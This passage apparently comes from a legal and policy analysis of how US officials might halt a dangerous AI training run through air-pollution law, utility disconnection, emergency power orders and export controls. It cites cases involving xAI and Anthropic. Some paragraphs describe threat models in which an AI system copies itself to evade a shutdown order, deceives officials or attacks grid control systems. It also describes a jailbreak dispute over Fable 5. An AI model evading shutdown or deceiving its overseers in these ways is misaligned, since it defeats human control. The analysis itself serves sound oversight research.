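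The department attached a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, about the military's use of Grok in Iran and elsewhere. Stanley said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks, and that a shortage of power or computing would "severely" affect many of the military's tools. But the department also told the judge that she had no authority to review its reasons, a theory under which the government could have ended the suit for a much weaker reason than national security.

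Mississippi backed the Justice Department and warned of damage to the state's economy. In July, the department said that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also supported the motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described this statement as correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing. The EPA had rejected xAI's reading of the permit rules only six months earlier.

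xAI filed its own motion to dismiss. Apart from the claim that its turbines were mobile, it argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that states hold primary responsibility for air quality, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported.

James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found several problems with the government's theory in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026). Congress had already given the government a way to displace a citizen suit by prosecuting the violation itself, but neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done so. The department relied on a Supreme Court case about the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government. But that statute expressly allows the government to dismiss such a suit over the plaintiff's objection,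 and it doesn't require plaintiffs to show that they were injured. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* adds that no court had adopted the department's central argument, which departed from the federal government's past positions.

Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that nearly every major federal environmental statute allows citizen suits. If the Justice Department wins, an administration that favors a data center could therefore end private suits over its water use and waste as well as its air pollution.

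### Judge Brown's two rulings

Judge Debra Brown ruled on the department's motion on October 19. She let the United States join the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that gave the government that power, and wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the law. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes her as saying she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant. Shortly before, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, had refused to pause the case, since Brown had not yet ruled.

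On October 30, the judge rejected xAI's motion in a 28-page opinion. She held that the NAACP was entitled to sue, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits were constitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She reasoned that such suits were constitutional because the plaintiffs were suing in their own name over harm to themselves, and so were not exercising the government's executive power. Stan reports that she accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court did not have to follow that view.

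Neither ruling establishes that xAI broke the law. At this stage a judge mostly takes the plaintiff's facts as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. xAI can still dispute the emissions figures, and it will probably argue that its reliance on the state's letter should reduce any penalty. But whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile is largely a legal question, and xAI has lost its best argument on that question unless an appeals court disagrees with Brown.

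The request for a preliminary injunction is the part of the case closest to a halt order, and it has moved slowly. Brown scheduled an evidentiary hearing for August 24, but on October 30 Earthjustice said she still had not ruled on the request, nearly six months after the NAACP made it. On November 30, Setty (2026) reported that the government was urging Brown to let it appeal her refusal to dismiss the suit. It needs permission because a party usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal such a ruling. Even if Brown agrees, the Fifth Circuit can decline to hear the appeal, and the case would continue in the meantime unless either court paused it.

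The Fifth Circuit may have some sympathy for the government, whose motion quotes a 2024 dissent in which one of the court's judges, Edith Jones, wrote that citizen suits may proceed "only with the consent of governing authorities". Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) describes both of Brown's rulings as setting up an appeal.

### What an injunction would stop

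A judge who finds a violation doesn't have to close the plant. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without a water pollution permit. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. xAI can ask for the same treatment. Stanley's statement could matter more when the judge chooses a remedy than it did on the motion to dismiss, because the judge would then have to weigh the public interest.

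If Brown ordered the turbines off, she would stop a power plant in Mississippi. The computers are in Tennessee, and the NAACP's claims don't concern what they do. xAI could keep running them on any other electricity it could get, and the order would no longer apply once the company's power generation complied with the law.

An owner can do that by getting a permit for the existing turbines, adding pollution controls, replacing them with permitted ones, or buying more power from the grid. xAI took the first route in July 2025, when the county health department in Memphis gave it a permit for 15 turbines at its original Colossus site. Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines in Southaven in March 2026, according to a letter from the governor. When those turbines were late, the regulator let xAI run some of the temporary ones for five more months, Lin reports. In August, the company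 said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which Tom's Hardware says could take at least a year.

The difficulty of replacing turbines quickly would help someone trying to halt a training run. Waits for some large turbines exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA, and a big new grid connection can also take years. An owner that lost its turbines could not easily replace them before the run was due to finish, but an ordinary lawsuit to shut them down is also slow.

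### A refused permit in New York

Even a hostile regulator can take a long time to shut down on-site power generation, as the case of Greenidge Generation shows. The company runs a gas plant on Seneca Lake in New York and uses much of the electricity to mine bitcoin there. Like AI training, bitcoin mining involves filling a building with specialized chips and supplying them with as much power as possible. In June 2022, the state's environmental agency refused to renew the plant's air permit because its emissions conflicted with New York's climate law.

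Greenidge kept running while it appealed within the agency, since New York law generally keeps an old permit in force until the agency makes a final decision on a timely renewal application. In May 2024, the agency confirmed its refusal and gave the company until September to close. Greenidge sued and stayed open. That November, a state judge annulled the refusal. He agreed that the agency could deny a permit on climate grounds, but found that it had not properly considered whether the plant was justified anyway. A year later, the agency agreed to give Greenidge a new permit with lower emission limits.

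The state government wanted to refuse Greenidge's permit, but after more than three years it had not closed the plant. An owner that never had a permit is in a weaker position than Greenidge because it has no old permit to keep in force. A plant whose owner applied early and complied with its permit would be very difficult to close this way.

### The emergency power

The fastest provision in the Clean Air Act is section 303. If the EPA receives evidence that a pollution source presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, public welfare or the environment, it can ask a federal court to stop the emissions immediately. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the EPA administrator can issue an order without going to court. The administrator must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm the evidence, but the order takes effect as soon as the EPA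 issues it. It lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the agency sues within that time. Congress also requires each state's air quality plan to provide a comparable emergency power, so a state might act without the EPA.

At least in principle, a plant that has its permits and complies with every limit can still present an emergency under Section 303. The EPA has used the power to shut down very large facilities. In November 1971, stagnant air trapped smoke over Birmingham, Alabama, and a federal judge used an earlier version of the provision to make 23 companies cut back or close until the weather changed. In May 2021, after a refinery on the island of St. Croix had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes, the EPA ordered it to stop operating for up to 60 days. The owners announced the next month that they would close it indefinitely.

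Gas turbines are a less obvious emergency because much of the harm from their exhaust, which aggravates asthma and can contribute to early deaths, builds up over months or years. In 2023, the EPA tried to use section 303 against a similarly gradual danger, the cancer risk from a Louisiana rubber plant. The government dropped that case in 2025, before the court decided whether the risk was imminent enough. A bad smog episode around a large turbine plant without pollution controls would be a stronger case, though the EPA would have to explain why it was closing that plant and not others nearby.

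Officials who feared the AI itself might still want to use an order that takes effect the same day, but the statute gives them no way to base the order on that fear. Congress defined "welfare" to include the effects of air pollution on property, economic values and personal comfort, so harm from an AI system escaping over a network would not count. The EPA can also demand "such other action as may be necessary", but only to deal with the endangerment that the pollution causes, which deleting model weights would not reduce.

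The officials' motive would matter less if the pollution were dangerous enough to justify the order by itself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. But it rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. An AI company would likely challenge an EPA order on the same ground. Officials would have asked the company to stop a training run a few days before the order, and its lawyers would ask why the EPA raised the pollution only after the company refused.

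Section 303 is therefore a poor substitute for a power to halt AI work. It would work best if officials wanted to stop a training run whose power plant was also polluting badly enough to close. It would not help against a dangerous run powered by clean turbines.

### The worked case without its turbines

Suppose the 300 MW of turbines in the worked case have no permits. If they pollute at the rate the NAACP alleged in April, they could emit about 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make the plant a major source. The table shows how soon each route might stop the turbines. The times for the two lawsuits are estimates.

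| Route | Who decides | When the turbines might stop |
|---|---|---|
| EPA suit under section 113 | A federal judge, after the EPA's 30-day notice | Two months or more |
| Citizen suit under section 304 | A federal judge | Several months, or longer if the government takes the owner's side |
| Emergency order under section 303 | The EPA administrator, with court review afterwards | The same day, if the pollution is a real emergency |

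If the turbines have valid permits and comply with them, the first two routes are closed.

Losing the turbines would leave the site with 200 MW from the grid, two fifths of its normal supply. If the dangerous training run needed no more than that, the owner could switch off everything else and continue the run at full speed. If the run had been using the whole site, its last 60 days of work would take 150 days, assuming that speed falls in proportion to power. The owner might try to make up the shortfall with its diesel generators. EPA rules let emergency engines run without a time limit in an emergency, but otherwise restrict most of them to 100 hours a year, mainly for testing. A company that lost power because of its own violation would struggle to show that the loss was an emergency.

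A Clean Air Act order would also leave the owner free to finish the training run on rented machines in another state. To prevent that, officials would need an order against the training itself.

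## Can officials cut the electricity?

A utility can disconnect a large customer in moments, but it needs a legal reason, and so does any official who orders it to act. Existing powers are mostly meant for protecting the grid or collecting unpaid bills. No federal power clearly lets an official disconnect a data center because its AI work is dangerous, except perhaps when that work threatens the grid. A disconnected data center may still run on its own generators.

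### Who controls the switch

The local utility serves each customer under a tariff, a set of terms that a state commission or another public body approves. The usual grounds for disconnection are unpaid bills, stolen power, unsafe wiring and equipment that disturbs other customers' supply. Some large customers also accept occasional interruptions in return for lower rates.

A utility has less freedom to drop a customer than a cloud provider does. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend an account it considers a security risk, whereas a utility generally must serve everyone in its territory who meets the tariff's terms. A utility that cuts off an AI company at an official's request therefore risks a lawsuit. A city-owned utility must also respect the customer's constitutional right to due process. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held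 that the city's utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. The same utility now serves xAI's Colossus. An AI company's lawyers would certainly cite the case, although it involved a household that the utility had billed twice, and a judge would probably allow faster action in a real emergency.

Grid operators such as PJM balance supply and demand across whole regions. If supply runs short, they can tell utilities to cut off customers (load shedding). The federal reliability standard for this, which the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) quotes, has three alert levels. Before requesting the highest, an operator must bring all available power plants online and use any agreements under which customers reduce their demand. The standard covers shortages, so it gives an operator no reason to disconnect a particular customer when there is enough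 power for everyone.

State commissions regulate most private utilities, and in some states they also control where a large customer can connect, as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* explains. A commission could perhaps approve a tariff that lets the utility disconnect a customer when a designated official declares the customer's AI work dangerous. The state's legislature might have to authorize this first, and the commission would need to approve the tariff well before the emergency.

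At least one city has cut off a customer who was dangerous for another reason. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti authorized the city to disconnect water and power at houses that repeatedly held large parties, and the city disconnected a house in the Hollywood Hills later that month. But Garcetti was acting in a declared emergency, the parties broke existing health orders, and the city owned the utility. Many state disaster laws give governors broad control over property and services, so a governor might try something similar, but would have to persuade a court that a training run counted as a disaster under the state's law.

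### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The Energy Department's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It applies in wartime, or when the energy secretary finds an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, by a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel, or by "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity would best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

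An official who wanted to disconnect an AI company would rely on the words "other causes" and "public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) says the section gives the department broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to the electricity system. However, the 39 events it lists for which the department used the power between 2000 and October 1, 2026 are storms, heat waves, blackouts and shortages. The orders kept plants running, connected grids or, in Puerto Rico, had the utility clear vegetation around power lines. None of the orders on the department's website even makes a power plant reduce its output. An order to stop delivering electricity to one customer when electricity is plentiful would be new.

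It would also conflict with a recent court decision. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court limited the department to acting on "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". The court described the section as "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (quoted in Hayek 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*). If keeping a power plant open for fear of future shortages falls outside the section, stopping a training run almost certainly does too.

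Still, by the time the court ruled, the Michigan plant had stayed open more than 15 months past its planned closing date of May 31, 2025. On November 13, about two months after losing, the Department of Energy issued another order to keep the plant available until February 2027, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The Act also requires challengers to ask the department to reconsider before they go to an appeals court, and the department can take 30 days to answer. A legally doubtful order against an AI company could therefore outlast a training run unless a judge suspended the order. The company would have a better chance of a quick suspension than the coal plant's opponents, because it could point to an immediate loss of electricity and the order would be unprecedented.

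### The October 2026 order

The Energy Department uses section 202(c) to move data centers off the grid to free electricity for other customers. In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would make backup generators at data centers, factories and shops available to them. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* describes this as an attempt to avoid rolling blackouts. Between May and October, the department issued twelve such orders, counting extensions. Seven went to PJM, two to the utility Duke Energy, and three to the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the Great Plains.

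PJM requested one of these orders on October 11. It expected demand of about 111,500 MW on October 13, with more than 61,000 MW of generation out of service, Hayek reports. Many plants close for maintenance in autumn, and the weather was unusually warm. The department issued Order No. 202-26-50 on October 12, effective from October 13 to 16. The order required PJM to run certain power plants as needed. It also allowed PJM, with help from local utilities, to direct backup generators to operate as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of alert. The department estimates that the country has 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

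The July order to PJM requires backup generators to operate when PJM calls on them, but exempts those that serve critical needs at places such as hospitals, water plants and defense facilities. If the generators can carry the full load, a training run continues at the same speed. The order would even help the owner in one respect, because Section 202(c) shields a company from environmental liability for what an order requires it to do. Diesel generators could therefore run when their permits would normally forbid it.

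These orders may have had little practical effect so far. PJM came close to calling on the backup generators on the evening of July 2, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much anyone has used them under the orders.

### An attack on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks that damage, or are about to damage, the reliability of critical electrical infrastructure. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The energy secretary can then issue orders without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time, and the president can extend them.

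Section 215A of the Federal Power Act could matter if AI agents running on a privately owned cluster were attacking the grid's control systems. The energy secretary could order the utility to disconnect the cluster. Orders under the section can also go to any "user" of critical electric infrastructure, which plausibly includes a data center drawing 200 MW from the transmission system. The secretary could therefore argue that the owner must stop the agents themselves, including those running on power from its own turbines. That would be close to an order to halt the AI work, although no court has said the section extends that far.

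The owner would object that the statute requires a "malicious act" and that nobody at the company meant any harm. The government would reply that breaking into a control system is malicious whoever or whatever does it. The break-in would also have to threaten the grid's reliability. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments from them. Section 215A probably wouldn't apply if the agent had entered only the utilities' billing systems, and it wouldn't apply to a worrying test result either.

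### Texas and the remote switch

Texas has gone further than most states in making sure that it can disconnect data centers during a shortage. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, mainly covers customers that could draw at least 75 MW at one site, though state regulators can choose a lower threshold. It has three main provisions on reducing their demand:

- Utilities must be able to curtail large customers that connect after December 31, 2025 when the grid has to shed load. The necessary equipment has to be in place before the customer connects. Some critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
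- New large customers must disclose backup generation that could supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, can have them either run those generators or reduce the power they draw.
- ERCOT must set up a program that pays large customers to reduce demand before a shortage becomes severe.

Under the law, the utility would already have a tested way to disconnect a single data center without blacking out its neighbors, which solves one practical problem with a power cutoff. The legal problem remains, because ERCOT can act only during a power shortage. Texas legislators could add a second ground for disconnection, such as a state official's finding that the customer's AI work is dangerous, without requiring new equipment. Even then, a data center with enough generation of its own could keep working.

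### What happens when a data center loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut an AI system's power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines that run the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They also warn that an AI system could copy itself to other machines faster than officials could issue an order, or move to computers outside the United States. A capable system might interfere with the order by deceiving the people who have to approve it or breaking into the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues criticize most proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

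If officials know where a data center is but its owner defies them, backup power is the main practical obstacle to cutting its electricity. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that data centers have equipment that detects disturbances and automatically switches them to backup power. This has happened several times in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A mass disconnection in July 2024 began when a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line near Fairfax, according to Reuters (2025). About 40 data centers switched to their own power in February 2025 after another line fault, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarizes news reports. The same equipment would keep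 a training run going if officials ordered the utility to cut the power.

Those interruptions were short, but backup power can last much longer. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental agency, reports that data centers ran on backup for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. A site that normally makes its own power may also have diesel generators. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid data center in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and switched to diesel.

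Grid operators worry about suddenly losing a large amount of demand, because surplus power can damage equipment. After the early events, PJM's Mike Bryson asked The Wall Street Journal what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disappeared at once. A later fault outside Washington switched 3,100 MW of demand to backup power in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, a newsletter item that gives few details. This risk is a weak argument against disconnecting one data center, because PJM coped with much larger losses without warning and could prepare for a planned loss of 200 MW.

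A growing number of sites may have no grid connection to cut. Axios cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of planned capacity, designed to use on-site power as their main supply. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act would exempt new power systems from much federal electricity regulation, including reliability standards, if they stay completely separate from the grid. Mondaq's *The DATA Act Of 2026 And The Future Of Data Center Development* notes that the exemption would end as soon as the owner connected to the grid, even for backup.

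Officials might instead try to close the pipeline that supplies a gas-fired site. But the main federal emergency power over gas, in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, has the same limitation as section 202(c). The president can allocate gas under the Act only during a severe shortage, to protect homes, hospitals and other high-priority users.

### Refusing a new site

States have more control over data centers that have not been built yet. On July 14, 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses construction of new data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year while officials write environmental standards for them. President Trump demanded a reversal the next day, and Hochul refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Texas paused grid approvals in August. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium bill because it had no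 exception for a project that the state had already approved.

These measures respond to electricity prices, water use and pollution, not to dangerous AI, and they don't cut power to data centers that are already running. The owner of an operating data center has much stronger grounds for a lawsuit than a company still seeking a permit or grid connection, because the owner usually has permits, a contract with the utility and a large investment to protect. In the worked case, a moratorium like New York's could keep the owner from building a second site, but the training run would continue at the first one.

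States also disagree about whether to use this control. The Regulatory Review reports that West Virginia has barred its counties and cities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". A company that could not build in New York could look for a site in West Virginia.

### The worked case without the grid

In the worked case, the owner has paid its bills, its wiring is safe and the grid has enough power. Federal officials have only a worrying test result. Neither the utility nor the Energy Department has a clear ground for disconnecting the site, so the officials would probably have to go to court, where they might as well ask for an order halting the training run itself.

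If officials find a way to cut off the grid supply anyway, the site still has 300 MW from its turbines. A run that needs no more than that can still finish on time, while one that was using the whole site slows to about three fifths of its speed. The owner may lose a few hours of work and have to restart from the last saved copy on fewer chips.

The diesel generators could make up the difference for a while. Assume they can supply 200 MW and the tanks hold two days of fuel at that rate, a plausible amount for a large data center. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the site would use about 336,000 gallons a day and need around 42 tanker trucks daily to keep running. If the owner had instead stored two days of fuel for the full 500 MW, the tanks would last five days at 200 MW.

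Air pollution rules might not stop the generators quickly. The EPA's definition of emergency engines includes those that power critical equipment when the utility's power fails, and the owner would argue that a forced disconnection counts as a power failure.

The table shows how long the owner would need to finish a run that had 60 days left at full power, assuming speed falls in proportion to power. The last row combines the grid cutoff with an environmental order against the turbines.

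| Power that remains | Supply | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines only | 300 MW | 100 days |
| Turbines, plus two days of diesel | 500 MW for two days, then 300 MW | About 99 days |
| Turbines, plus diesel with daily deliveries | 500 MW | 60 days |
| Two days of diesel only | 200 MW for two days, then nothing | The run stops after two days |

To stop the run within days, officials would have to cut off both main sources of power, the utility and the turbines, and block fuel deliveries. They would need separate legal grounds to act against the utility, the turbines and the fuel suppliers, and the owner could challenge each order in a different proceeding.

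## Can export controls stop a model or a cluster?

Export controls have already taken two AI models out of service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone that night. A similar letter would have much less effect on a training run at a privately owned cluster in the United States. Export law covers technology that crosses a border or reaches a foreign national, and a company can train a model without either happening.

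### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no license. To find out whether one does, a company works through roughly four questions:

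1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover nearly everything in the United States, but leave out, for example, information that is already public.
2. Is the item on the control list? BIS gives each listed item a classification number and the reasons for controlling it. Unlisted items can go to most countries without a license.
3. Where is it going? An advanced chip may need a license for China but not for Canada.
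4. Who will use it, and for what? Even an unlisted item needs a license if it is going to certain users or uses, such as a missile program or a hostile country's military intelligence service.

The rules also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or purpose within one foreign country. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. This rule doesn't apply to green-card holders or people with refugee status, but it does apply to an engineer on a work visa, so a company may need a license to show a design to one of its own employees.

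BIS usually changes these requirements by publishing a rule. It can act faster with an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. For example, Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it had received a letter covering its best AI chips, and BIS published broad restrictions on chip sales to China six weeks later.

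### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and addressed it to Dario Amodei. Anthropic had to obtain a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report on the text carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports, so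 it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it but did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the bureau's online portal, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the block as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic's other models stayed in service.

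These terms didn't stop Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so it couldn't identify a French student in Ohio, whom the rule also covered. The order was already in effect, and the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the users cut off included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models.

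The worldwide shutdown thus resulted partly from how Anthropic sold the model. A developer with fifty business customers could have asked each for a list of approved American users and restored some service within days.

### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that made a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls.

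Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

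Some observers suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. A federal judge struck down that decision in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he did not describe that evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the technical work to others in the department, citing its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the same center have since tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

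### Eighteen days

Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, the next working day. On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic could then give the model to organizations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under export control.

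He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for government testing and research.

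OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It did so without a public order. S&P Global reports that Kessler said at the July hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model if its developer didn't cooperate with the government before releasing it.

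Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the letter on June 23 in Washington, DC. It was an Anthropic customer with a contract to use Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the judge to set the letter aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also claimed no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm confirms in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

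### The two provisions in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item the export regulations cover, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national in the world. The law firm calls that breadth unprecedented but accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

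The other source is a section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, and its example, informing a person that a license is required, closely fits an is-informed letter. But the controls are for technologies that the government has identified through a process in the same section, which involves several departments and a public comment period. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

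Kessler answered a month later that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that license applications get. That is reasonable for the military intelligence regulation, but it doesn't address the statute's identification process. The department could point to a 2018 notice listing AI among the categories it was considering, but in that notice it asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and did not settle which ones they were.

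### Whether using a model is an export

A Fable 5 user sends a request over the internet to a data center and gets back an answer, while the model's weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might be controlling in this exchange: the weights, the dangerous answers and the use of the model.

Export law fits model weights best because the weights are the technology itself. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights is probably a release, but an ordinary user never receives a copy.

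Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. However, the letter covered the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

Treating all use as an export is the hardest position to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that a company does not export cloud software by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as it hands over no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

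The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because of this gap. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips and rented them in other countries instead. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter, so Anthropic could have argued that Congress was still deciding whether to grant a power he had already used. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

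Legion might also have relied on the exception for published software. The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic, because the regulations don't apply to software that is already widely available. The defense seems weak for Fable 5, because millions of people could use the model but none could download it. The exception would be much more useful to a developer that had posted its weights online for anyone to copy.

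### The case for the government

The government has a better case than Lutnick made in his short letter. Congress clearly meant to let the Commerce Department act against one company without first writing a rule. The military intelligence regulation covers any item subject to the export rules, and the weights of a model with unusual hacking abilities are plausibly such an item. A restriction that applied only to Chinese and Russian users would also be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Canada.

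The department could also argue that using a model can amount to taking it. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. This is a good reply for foreigners inside the United States, but it is less complete for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

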